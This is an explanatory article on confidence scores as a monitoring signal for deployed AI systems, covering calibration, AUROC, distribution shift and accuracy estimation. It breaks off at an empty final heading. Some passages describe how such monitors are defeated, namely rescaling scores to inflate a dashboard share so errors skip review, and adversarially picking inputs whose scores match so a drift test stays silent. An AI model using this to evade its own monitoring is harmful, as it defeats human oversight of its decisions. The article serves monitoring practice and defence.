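# Model confidence scores as a monitoring signal for AI decisions: what they reveal and where they mislead

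## What a confidence score is and how it is used to watch a system

A confidence score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that accompanies an AI system's output and represents the chance that the output is correct. Fraud detectors, medical image classifiers and language models can all produce one. Organisations use these scores to decide which outputs a person should review and to judge whether the system as a whole still works. They use scores for the second purpose mainly because they often lack the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each decision.

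It can take days or even years to learn whether a decision was right. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls this wait the "blind period". In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long it took to block a card after its first fraudulent payment in a real detection system. Only 1% of the blocks came within an hour and 30% within a day. Most came within a week to ten days, and cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. A loan may default months after the lender approves it, and a clinical outcome can take years.

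Some outcomes never become known. A lender that rejects an applicant will not learn whether the applicant would have repaid, so the known outcomes are a skewed sample of all the decisions. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from delay. Measured accuracy is out of date when labels (another word for ground truth) arrive late but regardless of what the model decided. It is biased when the model's decision determines which labels arrive, and waiting longer does not remove the bias.

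Practitioners know the problem of missing ground truth well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists it among the barriers to finding out whether a system still works as intended. Plans for dealing with it are less common. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

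Confidence scores, by contrast, are available immediately for every decision, which makes it appealing to chart the daily share of scores above 0.9.

### Where the scores come from

A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, and its score is usually the largest of the probabilities it computes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, set out the standard recipe. The network produces a raw number $z_j$ for each possible class $j$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

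$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad s = \max_j p_j .$$

With three classes and raw numbers 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system answers with the first class, and the confidence score $s$ is 0.67. This doesn't guarantee that answers with this score are right 67% of the time, because the softmax function turns any three numbers into probabilities that sum to 1.

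Language models offer more ways to get a confidence score. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods and sorts them into three families: those that read token probabilities, those that compare repeated answers, and those that ask the model how confident it is.

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each token it produces. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, and twenty give 0.12. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which removes the effect of length and gives 0.9 in both cases. Token probabilities also reflect an answer's wording as well as the fact it states. A model can put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris and still spread it over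 several phrasings.

Many organisations cannot get token probabilities from their models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked commercial models released up to March 2026. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes much the same restrictions.

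An operator can measure agreement among repeated samples without such access. If the operator asks the model the same question ten times and seven answers match, the score is 0.7. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. In one of their examples, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Disagreement exposes this kind of arbitrary error, but ten identical wrong answers would score 1.0, so it cannot expose an error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception in its training data.

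The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one in the prompt, say a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. This number is called stated confidence. The method works with any language model and takes almost no extra computation, but the numbers tend to be too high.

An agent, which is a system that carries out a task over many steps, poses a different question, because the output is a whole piece of work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the score here as the estimated probability that an agent will succeed at a task, given the information available at that moment. For a coding task that information might be:

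- before the work starts, the task description and the existing code;
- during the work, the steps so far;
- afterwards, the proposed change.

The probability of any single word is a poor guide to whether a long chain of edits and commands will end in working code. Some studies also ask the model to forecast its chance of success before it starts work. The first experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) collects a forecast for each of 1,140 Python tasks and compares the average with the share of tasks the model solves. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks for forecasts based only on the task description, because an operator could use them to decide how much effort to spend or whether to switch to a stronger model.

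A softmax output of 0.9, agreement among nine of ten sampled answers, and a model's statement that it is 90% sure can all be written as 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they come from quite different procedures. Each kind of score needs its own comparison with ground truth before anyone can read it as a probability.

### Calibration and discrimination

That comparison has two parts. Calibration concerns the level of the scores. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the definition for AI systems is the same. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, write it as

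$$P(C = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $S$ is the score and $C$ equals 1 when the output is correct. Among outputs with a score of 0.8, in other words, 80% are correct, and likewise for every other score.

Real systems only come near this, so researchers measure the distance. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or simply calibration error. It sorts $n$ outputs into $M$ bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

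$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Here is the calculation for an invented batch of 1,000 decisions in three bins.

| Scores in the bin | Decisions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.75 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 and above | 500 | 0.95 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

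The calibration error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. The scores are too high in every bin, so the average confidence over the whole batch (0.81) exceeds the accuracy (0.71) by the same 0.10.

Average confidence can equal accuracy even when the calibration error is not zero. Suppose the numbers of correct decisions in the three bins had been 160, 225 and 425. Accuracy would then be 0.81, equal to the average confidence, because scores that are too low in the bottom bin offset scores that are too high in the top one. The calibration error would still be 0.10. Average confidence would match accuracy on this batch but not on a later batch with a different proportion of easy cases.

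Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, shows that calibration error depends on where the bin edges fall, which matters because modern models crowd most of their scores into the top few bins. Calibration error can also make the scores of a system that is nearly always right look more informative than they are, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns. A model with 97% accuracy that gave every answer a score of 0.99 would have a calibration error of just 0.02, but its scores would not help identify the 3% of answers that were wrong.

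Finding those errors depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance.

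A system can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a system makes ten decisions, five of them right with a score of 0.98 and five wrong with a score of 0.95. Its AUROC is 1, since every correct decision outranks every incorrect one, but its calibration is very poor, since the scores average 0.965 and half the decisions are wrong. Pavlovic gives an example of the reverse, a classifier that labels ten animal pictures "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 each, when seven of them show cats. Its calibration error is zero, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones because they are all the same.

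The first fault is much easier to repair. An engineer can use some labelled examples to map the raw scores to lower ones without changing their order, which makes the classifier that reports 0.98 and 0.95 useful. Such a mapping can't help the classifier that always reports 0.7, because every case would still get the same score.

The source of the score also matters within a single model. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, gave school mathematics problems to a small Llama model. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, hardly above chance, while a score from its token probabilities reached 0.84. AUROC, which measures how well scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, is safer to compare here than the level of the scores, because the researchers rescaled the token-based scores to fit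 the range from 0 to 1, which largely determines their level.

### Routing, alarms and estimates of accuracy

A threshold lets an organisation act on scores. The high-confidence share is the fraction of outputs with scores at or above the threshold. It reflects only whether each score reaches the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.9, a batch in which every score is 0.91 and a batch in which every score is 0.99 both have a share of 100%.

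Whether the scores must be calibrated depends on what the threshold is for. One purpose is routing, in which people review the low-scoring cases and the rest go through automatically. Kaddour and colleagues consider this use for coding agents and warn that it becomes dangerous if the forecasts are poorly calibrated. A reviewer with time for 50 cases a day needs only good discrimination, because she wants the 50 most likely errors and can find them from the order of the scores. An organisation that wants to promise that no more than 5% of the automatic decisions are wrong also needs calibration, at least near the threshold.

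An operator can also use scores as an alarm by recording their usual distribution and watching for departures from it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) tests this kind of scheme on accuracy and, for use when no feedback arrives, on confidence. Kivimäki and colleagues describe a simple statistical method, the control charts of factory quality control, which typically sound an alarm when a measured fraction strays more than three standard deviations from its usual value. For example, if 80% of decisions usually have high confidence, then in batches of 1,000 independent decisions one standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points, and the limits are near 76% and 84%.

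This kind of alarm requires only that the scores be stable in normal times, not that they be calibrated or discriminate between correct and incorrect decisions. A share of 72% therefore shows that something about the inputs or the system has changed, but not that more decisions are wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practice, notes that the shifts such methods detect may not affect performance.

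The most ambitious use is to estimate current accuracy from the scores alone. The simplest way is to average them, so if the scores in today's batch average 0.87, the estimate is 87% correct. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that this works when the scores are well calibrated on today's cases. Even then, accuracy may be the wrong measure. Li and colleagues point out that when one class is rare, as with lesions in a brain scan, a model can approach 100% accuracy by never predicting that class.

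The share of scores above a threshold can also estimate accuracy, if the threshold is chosen using labelled data. Kivimäki and colleagues describe a method for this called average thresholded confidence. If a model errs on 12% of its labelled examples, the method finds the score below which 12% of those examples fall, say 0.64. If 80% of a new batch scores above 0.64, the estimated accuracy is 80%. A dashboard is likely to use a threshold such as 0.9 that someone picked because it is a round number, and the share above that kind of threshold is not an estimate of accuracy.

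### When the cases change, and when the answers do

All of this depends on a comparison with labelled past cases. Current cases can differ from these in two ways, which affect scores very differently.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of incoming cases while the correct answer for any given case stays the same. For example, a shop might use a model to approve or refuse refund requests. After Christmas, it receives far more requests to refund unwanted gifts without a receipt. The rules have not changed, but the model now faces many more cases of a kind it rarely saw before. If $x$ is the case and $y$ is the correct answer, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same.

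Concept shift occurs when the correct answer for the same kind of case changes, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes. In March the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. A request that arrives on day 20 was valid in February but is invalid after the change.

The gift requests look different from the usual ones, so the model may well give them lower scores, and the high-confidence share may change. After the rule change, the requests look the same as before. Unless someone updates the model, it gives the day-20 request the same answer and score as in February, and the high-confidence share doesn't change while errors accumulate. Solozobov accordingly classes covariate shift, but not concept shift, as observable without labels. He notes that fraudsters deliberately exploit this by changing their methods while keeping the statistical profile of their payments the same as that of legitimate ones.

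Even without any shift, the share of high-confidence decisions doesn't show how many of them are correct. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 decisions a day and give 800 of them a score above 0.9, so the dashboard shows 80% for both. The first system is right on 760 of the 800, or 95%, and the second on 600, or 75%. If the organisation accepts everything above 0.9 without review, 40 errors a day get through from the first system and 200 from the second. Telling the systems apart requires ground truth, but not much of it. Someone who checked 50 random high-confidence decisions from each would expect to find two or three errors in the first system and twelve or thirteen in the second.

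## What mathematics says the scores can and cannot show

How much an organisation can learn from its confidence scores without ground truth depends on what it assumes. If the scores are calibrated on current cases, their average estimates the system's accuracy with a known margin of error. Under the same assumption, the share of cases with high scores gives only a wide range for the accuracy. Without an assumption about how current cases differ from past ones, no calculation on the scores can give the accuracy.

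### Why average confidence estimates accuracy

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that the average of calibrated scores is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, which means that over many batches it is neither too high nor too low on average. Their proof uses Bayes' rule, but sorting the decisions by score gives the same result:

1. Take all the decisions with a particular score $s$. Calibration means that a fraction $s$ of them are correct.
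2. Suppose these decisions are a fraction $p(s)$ of the total. The correct ones among them are then a fraction $s \cdot p(s)$ of the total. For example, if 40% of all decisions have a score of 0.95, then 38% of all decisions have that score and are correct.
3. Adding up the correct decisions at every score gives the accuracy, and the same sum is the definition of the mean score:

$$P(C = 1) = \sum_s s \, p(s) = \mathbb{E}[S].$$

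4. The average score in a random batch has the expected value $\mathbb{E}[S]$, so its expected value is the accuracy.

The estimate also becomes more precise as batches grow. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of $n$ independent scores has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$. Its standard deviation is therefore at most 5 percentage points for 100 decisions and 0.5 percentage points for 10,000.

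Average confidence equals accuracy if the scores are calibrated on today's cases, but calibration on last year's cases doesn't guarantee that. If the scores are somewhat miscalibrated, average confidence still can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error on the same cases, because overconfidence at some scores and underconfidence at others offset each other in the average. For example, if today's calibration error is 0.03, average confidence is within 3 percentage points of today's accuracy, but measuring that error requires labels for today's cases.

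Many two-class systems report the probability of one class, which an operator must convert into the probability that the decision is right. If a fraud detector gives a payment a 3% chance of being fraudulent and lets it through, the confidence score for that decision is 0.97. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) make this conversion in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, then estimate other performance measures from the same scores. Suppose the detector flags 10 payments out of 1,000, with an average fraud probability of 0.7, and passes the other 990, with an average of 0.01. The expected number of frauds is 7 among the flagged payments and 9.9 among the rest. Expected accuracy is 98.7%, and the high-confidence share could well be 99%, but the detector catches only about 41% of the fraud.

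### The margin of error

Even with perfect calibration, the accuracy of a particular batch varies by luck. Kivimäki and colleagues treat each decision as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with a probability equal to the confidence score. If the tosses are independent, the number of correct decisions $K$ follows a Poisson binomial distribution. This is like the ordinary binomial distribution, except that each toss has its own probability. Its mean and variance are

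$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \sum_i s_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(K) = \sum_i s_i (1 - s_i).$$

If 400 of 500 decisions have a score of 0.95 and the other 100 have a score of 0.60, the expected number of correct decisions is 400 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.60 = 440, or 88%. The variance is 400 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 43, so the standard deviation is about 6.6 decisions. The 95% range, 1.96 standard deviations either side of 440, is roughly 427 to 453 correct decisions, or 85.4% to 90.6%.

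This calculation approximates the distribution with a bell curve, which works well for a batch of this size. The exact formula adds up the probabilities of every possible set of correct decisions, and 500 decisions have too many such sets to list. Kivimäki and colleagues compute the exact distribution almost instantly with an algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform.

Using the individual scores narrows the range slightly. If we knew only that each decision had an 88% chance of being right, the binomial distribution would give a range of 85.2% to 90.8%.

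The range accounts for chance but not for miscalibration. If the decisions scored 0.95 were right only 90% of the time, the expected accuracy would be 84%, below the bottom of the range. The range also depends on the decisions being independent. Suppose the 100 decisions at 0.60 were ten sets of ten near-identical requests, and the system got each set either all right or all wrong. The expected accuracy would still be 88%, but the variance would rise from 43 to 259 and the 95% range would widen to about 82% to 94%. Such repeated requests are common enough in office work that an operator should look for them before relying on the narrower range.

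### What the high-confidence share adds

In the batch of 500, the share of scores at or above 0.9 is 80%. Someone who knew only this share, and that the scores came from a calibrated two-class model, could say much less about accuracy. The 80% of decisions above the threshold have scores between 0.9 and 1. The other 20% have scores between 0.5 and 0.9, because the larger of two probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 0.5. Accuracy equals the mean score, so it is lowest when every score is at the bottom of its band and highest when every score is at the top:

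$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82, \qquad 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98.$$

If a fraction $h$ of scores are at or above a threshold $t$, and $m$ is the lowest score the system can give, accuracy lies between $ht + (1-h)m$ and $h + (1-h)t$. The table shows the range for a calibrated two-class model with a threshold of 0.9.

| High-confidence share | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
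|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% |
| 80% | 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 86% | 99% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

Every pair of ranges overlaps except the first and last, so a change in the share doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, 80% of them are 0.99 and the rest are 0.88. On Tuesday, 90% are 0.91 and the rest are 0.55. The share rises from 80% to 90%, but accuracy falls from 96.8% to 87.4%.

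The ranges are even wider for systems that can give lower scores. With ten classes, the top score can be as low as 0.1, and a share of 80% is consistent with any accuracy from 74% to 98%. If the scores aren't calibrated, any accuracy is possible, whatever the share.

An operator who can calculate the share already has the individual scores and can learn more from them. For example, Kivimäki and colleagues show how to estimate the number of errors on each side of a threshold by adding up $1 - s$ for the decisions on that side. In the batch of 500, this method gives 20 expected errors among the 400 decisions above 0.9 and 40 among the 100 below it. If people review only the second group, they should find two thirds of the errors and miss the other 20.

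### Choosing a threshold that makes the share an estimate

Average thresholded confidence, the method that reads accuracy from the share above a threshold chosen on labelled cases, comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. On the labelled cases, the threshold $t$ makes the fraction of lower scores equal the error rate:

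$$P_{\text{past}}(S < t) = P_{\text{past}}(C = 0).$$

The rule assumes that the number of wrong decisions above the threshold equals the number of right decisions below it. Here is one way that 1,000 labelled decisions could divide in the earlier example, where the error rate was 12% and the threshold was 0.64.

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 and above | 830 | 50 | 880 |
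| Below 0.64 | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The 50 wrong decisions above the threshold offset the 50 correct ones below it. On any later batch, the error of the estimate is exactly the difference between these two groups:

$$\text{estimate} - \text{accuracy} = P(S \ge t,\, C = 0) - P(S < t,\, C = 1).$$

The method therefore works on new cases if the two groups stay equal in size. Unlike average confidence, it doesn't need calibrated scores, but the unlabelled data can't show whether the groups are still equal.

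Garg and colleagues analyse an artificial problem in which the fraction of scores below a threshold still matches the error rate after the mix of cases changes. Each case has one feature that always determines the right answer and another that usually agrees with it but sometimes misleads. In a photograph of an animal, these might be the animal's shape and the background. The classifier relies partly on the background, so it makes mistakes only when the background is misleading. Suppose 10% of the labelled photographs have misleading backgrounds and the classifier gets 40% of those wrong, so its overall error rate is 4%. The threshold is then set so that 4% of scores fall below it, and in this problem those scores all belong to photographs with misleading backgrounds. If such photographs later make up half of the total, the error rate and the fraction of scores below the threshold both rise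 to 20%, so the estimate remains correct.

The guarantee depends on enough labelled examples of the cases that cause the mistakes. With 10,000 labelled photographs, of which 1,000 have misleading backgrounds, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 7 points of the truth with 95% probability.

The estimate becomes inaccurate if the photographs with misleading backgrounds get harder to classify. Garg and colleagues consider a shift in which the clearest examples disappear. Suppose half the photographs have misleading backgrounds, and the half of these with the clearest shapes are replaced by others with less clear shapes. The classifier now gets 80% of the photographs with misleading backgrounds wrong, but only 60% of them have scores below the threshold. The estimated accuracy is 70% and the true accuracy is 60%.

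Garg and colleagues also try a version that replaces the top probability with negative entropy, which takes account of all the class probabilities. For example, the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same top probability, but the second has higher entropy, meaning more uncertainty. Both versions estimated accuracy better than older methods on most of the image and text data they used, though the size of the errors varied greatly with the kind of shift.

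In the batch of 500, 80% of the scores were above the 0.9 threshold, but the expected accuracy was 88%. Anyone who read the first figure as the accuracy would have underestimated the expected accuracy by 8 percentage points.

### Raising the share without changing a decision

The share also depends on the scale of the scores, which can change while every decision stays the same. In a two-class model, the confidence score comes from the log-odds $L$, which is the gap between the larger and the smaller of the model's two raw numbers:

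$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}.$$

A log-odds of 1.5 gives a score of 0.82. If an engineer doubles all the raw numbers, the log-odds becomes 3 and the score becomes 0.95. The larger raw number is still larger after doubling, so the model chooses the same class and its accuracy does not change.

Doubling the log-odds of every score can greatly increase the share of cases that pass a threshold of 0.9. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a log-odds of about 2.2, so after the doubling, every case with an old log-odds above 1.1, or an old score above 0.75, passes. If 40% of the scores were above 0.9 and another 40% were between 0.75 and 0.9, the share doubles from 40% to 80% with no change in accuracy.

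Engineers have good reasons to make such changes. Temperature scaling, a standard way to calibrate a model, divides all its raw numbers by a constant, and dividing by 0.5 doubles them. Garg and colleagues note that temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class. In a two-class model, it also doesn't change the order of the scores, so if someone chooses the threshold for average thresholded confidence again after the scaling, the same cases fall below it and the estimate stays the same. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the cases that fall below it can change.

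This makes the share a poor target. A team told to raise it from 40% to 80% could rescale the scores with one line of code, lower the threshold, or divert difficult cases before they reach the model. If people review only the cases that score below the threshold, rescaling also lets more errors skip review. Suppose the batch has 1,000 decisions and the old scores were calibrated, with an average of 0.82 in the band between 0.75 and 0.9. The 400 decisions in that band would now skip review, and about 72 of them would be wrong.

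Setting a target for the share also penalises teams for correcting scores that are too high, because calibration lowers the share. A dashboard then shows a decline just as the scores become more trustworthy. Average confidence has the same weakness as a target, because doubling the raw numbers raises it too. Comparing either number between two months is meaningful only if nobody has changed the model or its scoring in between, or if someone has recalibrated the scores after the change.

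### When the same scores fit different accuracies

Both estimators need an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones, and Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. Suppose an operator knows everything about the past cases and their correct answers, and everything about the new cases except their answers. Without further assumptions, she can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases only if this information leaves one possible relation between those cases and their answers.

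The proof assumes that two different relations between cases and correct answers fit the operator's information equally well. Wherever the two disagree, a classifier could give the answer that the second makes more likely. It would then be more accurate if the second relation were true than if the first were. The new cases, the classifier's outputs and its scores would be identical either way, so the operator could not determine which accuracy was the real one. Working out the accuracy of any classifier is therefore as hard as learning the true relation, which would be enough to build the best possible classifier.

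The difficulty arises even when the only possible explanations are two ordinary ones, covariate shift and label shift. In label shift, some answers become more common while the cases with each answer look the same as before. Kivimäki and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, which makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms.

A hypothetical clinic uses a simple model that diagnoses an illness whenever a patient has a fever. Last month, half the patients had the illness. Of those who had it, 90% had a fever, compared with 30% of the others. The model was right for 80% of patients, and 60% of all patients had a fever. This month 78% have a fever.

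The illness may have spread. If fever is as common as before among patients with the illness and among those without it, then 80% of patients must now be ill. The model is right for 90% of the ill and 70% of the others, so its accuracy has risen to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.

Alternatively, the clinic may have put up a notice telling people with a fever to come in. In that case, as last month, 75% of patients with a fever have the illness and 87.5% of those without a fever don't. Accuracy has fallen to 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875, or about 78%.

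Scores calibrated on last month's patients would be 0.75 for those with a fever and 0.875 for those without, so average confidence this month is 78% whichever explanation is true. That average matches the model's accuracy if the notice caused the change, but is 8 points too low if the illness has spread. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can work for every kind of shift.

A bigger sample of unlabelled cases doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this for a related task, in which a system gives a set of possible answers instead of one. More cases give a more exact picture of the inputs but can't reveal how the answers arise. Guarantees are still possible if an operator can justify assuming covariate shift, label shift or some other link with the past. In practice, most methods assume covariate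 shift, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes. An operator can sometimes support that assumption with outside knowledge, such as the date when the notice went up.

### Why pure concept shift leaves no trace

Concept shift is the worst case for any method that works without labels, because if the correct answers change while the incoming cases stay the same, no statistic of the inputs can reveal the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) explains that any monitor without labels calculates some function $T(X)$ of the input $X$. If the distribution of $X$ hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of $T(X)$, whatever has happened to the answers.

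A fixed model's confidence score depends only on the input, so it can't show that the correct answer has changed when the inputs haven't. The same is true of the high-confidence share, average confidence and the whole histogram of scores. Adding a second model doesn't help, because the disagreement between two fixed models also depends only on the input. Asking a language model the same question ten times doesn't help either, because its random choices are unrelated to the change in the correct answer.

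Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans that the US company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and tracked four quantities in each later year: the distributions of the model's scores, inputs and confidence, and the uncertainty of its predictions. He then swapped "repaid" and "defaulted" for a growing fraction of the loans, from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards. The swaps changed none of the four quantities. If a model was right 80% of the time, swapping a random quarter of the outcomes would reduce its accuracy to 65%.

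The result was certain in advance because none of the four calculations uses the answers, so Solozobov presents it as a check that his software worked rather than as a discovery. In another test, he added noise to three of the inputs, including income. The measurements changed by the same amount whether or not he also swapped some of the answers. An alarm set off by the noise would therefore not have revealed the additional errors.

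Pure concept shift is an extreme case, and real changes often affect both the answers and the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this mixture drift and notes that methods without labels can detect it. However, they detect only the change in the inputs, so the size of the alarm is not a reliable measure of the number of new errors. An operator can also monitor information that the model doesn't use. For the shop that cut its refund period, a log of policy changes would reveal the problem immediately. For changes that no record captures, someone has to check a sample of decisions.

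### Shifts that the scores conceal

Inputs can change drastically without changing the confidence scores, because a score reduces a whole document or image to one number, and very different cases can have the same number. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows how large such a hidden change can be, using a statistical test that ranks each new score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The test places imaginary bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and a growing stake is evidence of a change.

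The data are pairs of numbers $(x, y)$, both averaging 0, in which the best prediction of $y$ is half of $x$. The score measures how well the true $y$ fits the prediction, so this test, unlike a confidence monitor, uses the correct answers. After 10,000 pairs, the averages of $x$ and $y$ both move to 2. The old rule predicts an average $y$ of 1, so the fit becomes worse and the stake grows to more than $10^{255}$. In a second run, the averages move much further, to 20 for $x$ and 10 for $y$. The pairs still fit the old rule as well as before because 10 is half of 20, so the ranks stay even and the stake shrinks.

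This second change leaves the relation between $x$ and $y$ the same, so the predictions remain valid. It is an extreme covariate shift, although Solozobov cites the result as a formal version of undetectable concept shift. The hidden change still matters to someone who wants to know whether the data have changed.

A later paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), proves that, for independent cases, this kind of test can't detect any shift that preserves the distribution of the scores. Its example shows that such a shift can be harmful. The test monitors the ordinary confidence score of a classifier that recognises handwritten digits with 92.6% accuracy. The experiment replaces each digit in a test stream with a handwritten letter, picked at random from the five whose confidence scores are closest to the digit's. The classifier can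 answer only with digits, so it is wrong every time, but its confidence scores have almost the same distribution as before and the test gives no alarm.

This required deliberately selecting the letters. When letters arrived without such selection, the test detected them quickly, so the example doesn't suggest that confidence scores usually miss such a drastic change. The practical worry is an adversary who knows the scoring function and picks cases to match. A monitor that examined the images would have a good chance of catching the substitution, which is a reason to track the inputs as well as the scores.

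The same paper divides a shift into a visible part and a hidden one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If $P$ is the old distribution of cases and $T$ the new one, then

$$D(P \,\|\, T) = D(P_S \,\|\, T_S) + \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[D(P_{\cdot \mid s} \,\|\, T_{\cdot \mid s})\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is the change in the distribution of scores. The second is the change in the mix of cases that share a score, averaged over the old scores. A chart of confidence scores can show only the first.

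### Groups that share a score

A change in the mix of cases can lower accuracy even with no adversary and no change in the correct answers. Suppose a system gives every decision a score of 0.9 and handles two groups of cases. It is right on 95% of group A and 70% of group B. When 80% of cases come from group A, the accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%, so the system is perfectly calibrated. When the mix changes to 50/50, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 82.5%, but every score is still 0.9.

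Average confidence therefore stays at 90%, and the share of scores at or above 0.9 stays at 100%. The margin of error is also misleading. For 500 decisions, the 95% range is about 87.4% to 92.6%, but true accuracy is well below that. The visible part of the divergence is zero for this shift.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this weakness in general. It gives the example of a model that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of patients. Suppose the set consists of two equal subgroups, and that everyone in one has cancer but only 20% of the other do. The overall rate is then 60%, so the model is calibrated even though its score is 40 percentage points away from the actual rate in each subgroup.

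The resulting loss of quality is called the grouping loss. One common measure of it is the variance of the true probability among cases with the same score. For groups A and B at the original 80/20 mix, this is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.01. Reducing calibration error to zero doesn't change the grouping loss. If the grouping loss is zero, every case with a given score has the same chance of being right. As long as those chances stay the same, a change in the mix of cases can't disturb the calibration, and average confidence remains a sound estimate of accuracy.

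Nobody can measure grouping loss directly, because that would require knowing the true probability for each case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate a lower limit by dividing the cases that share a score into regions and comparing the fraction of correct answers in each. They find grouping loss in widely used image and language models, particularly on data that differ from the training data.

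An operator who knows the groups and has enough labelled cases from each can correct the scores in this example by replacing the common score of 0.9 with 0.95 for group A and 0.70 for group B. The table shows what she would see before and after the mix of groups changes.

| Mix of A and B | True accuracy | Average confidence, one score for all | Share, one score for all | Average confidence, separate scores | Share, separate scores |
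|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 50/50 | 82.5% | 90% | 100% | 82.5% | 50% |

With separate scores, average confidence follows accuracy exactly. The share also falls, but by 30 points when accuracy falls by 7.5. This fix works only for groups that are recorded in the data. If the cases in group B differ in a way that isn't recorded, such as coming from a new supplier whose invoices look like everyone else's, the operator can't give them a separate score.

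## Experiments that estimate accuracy while the answers are hidden

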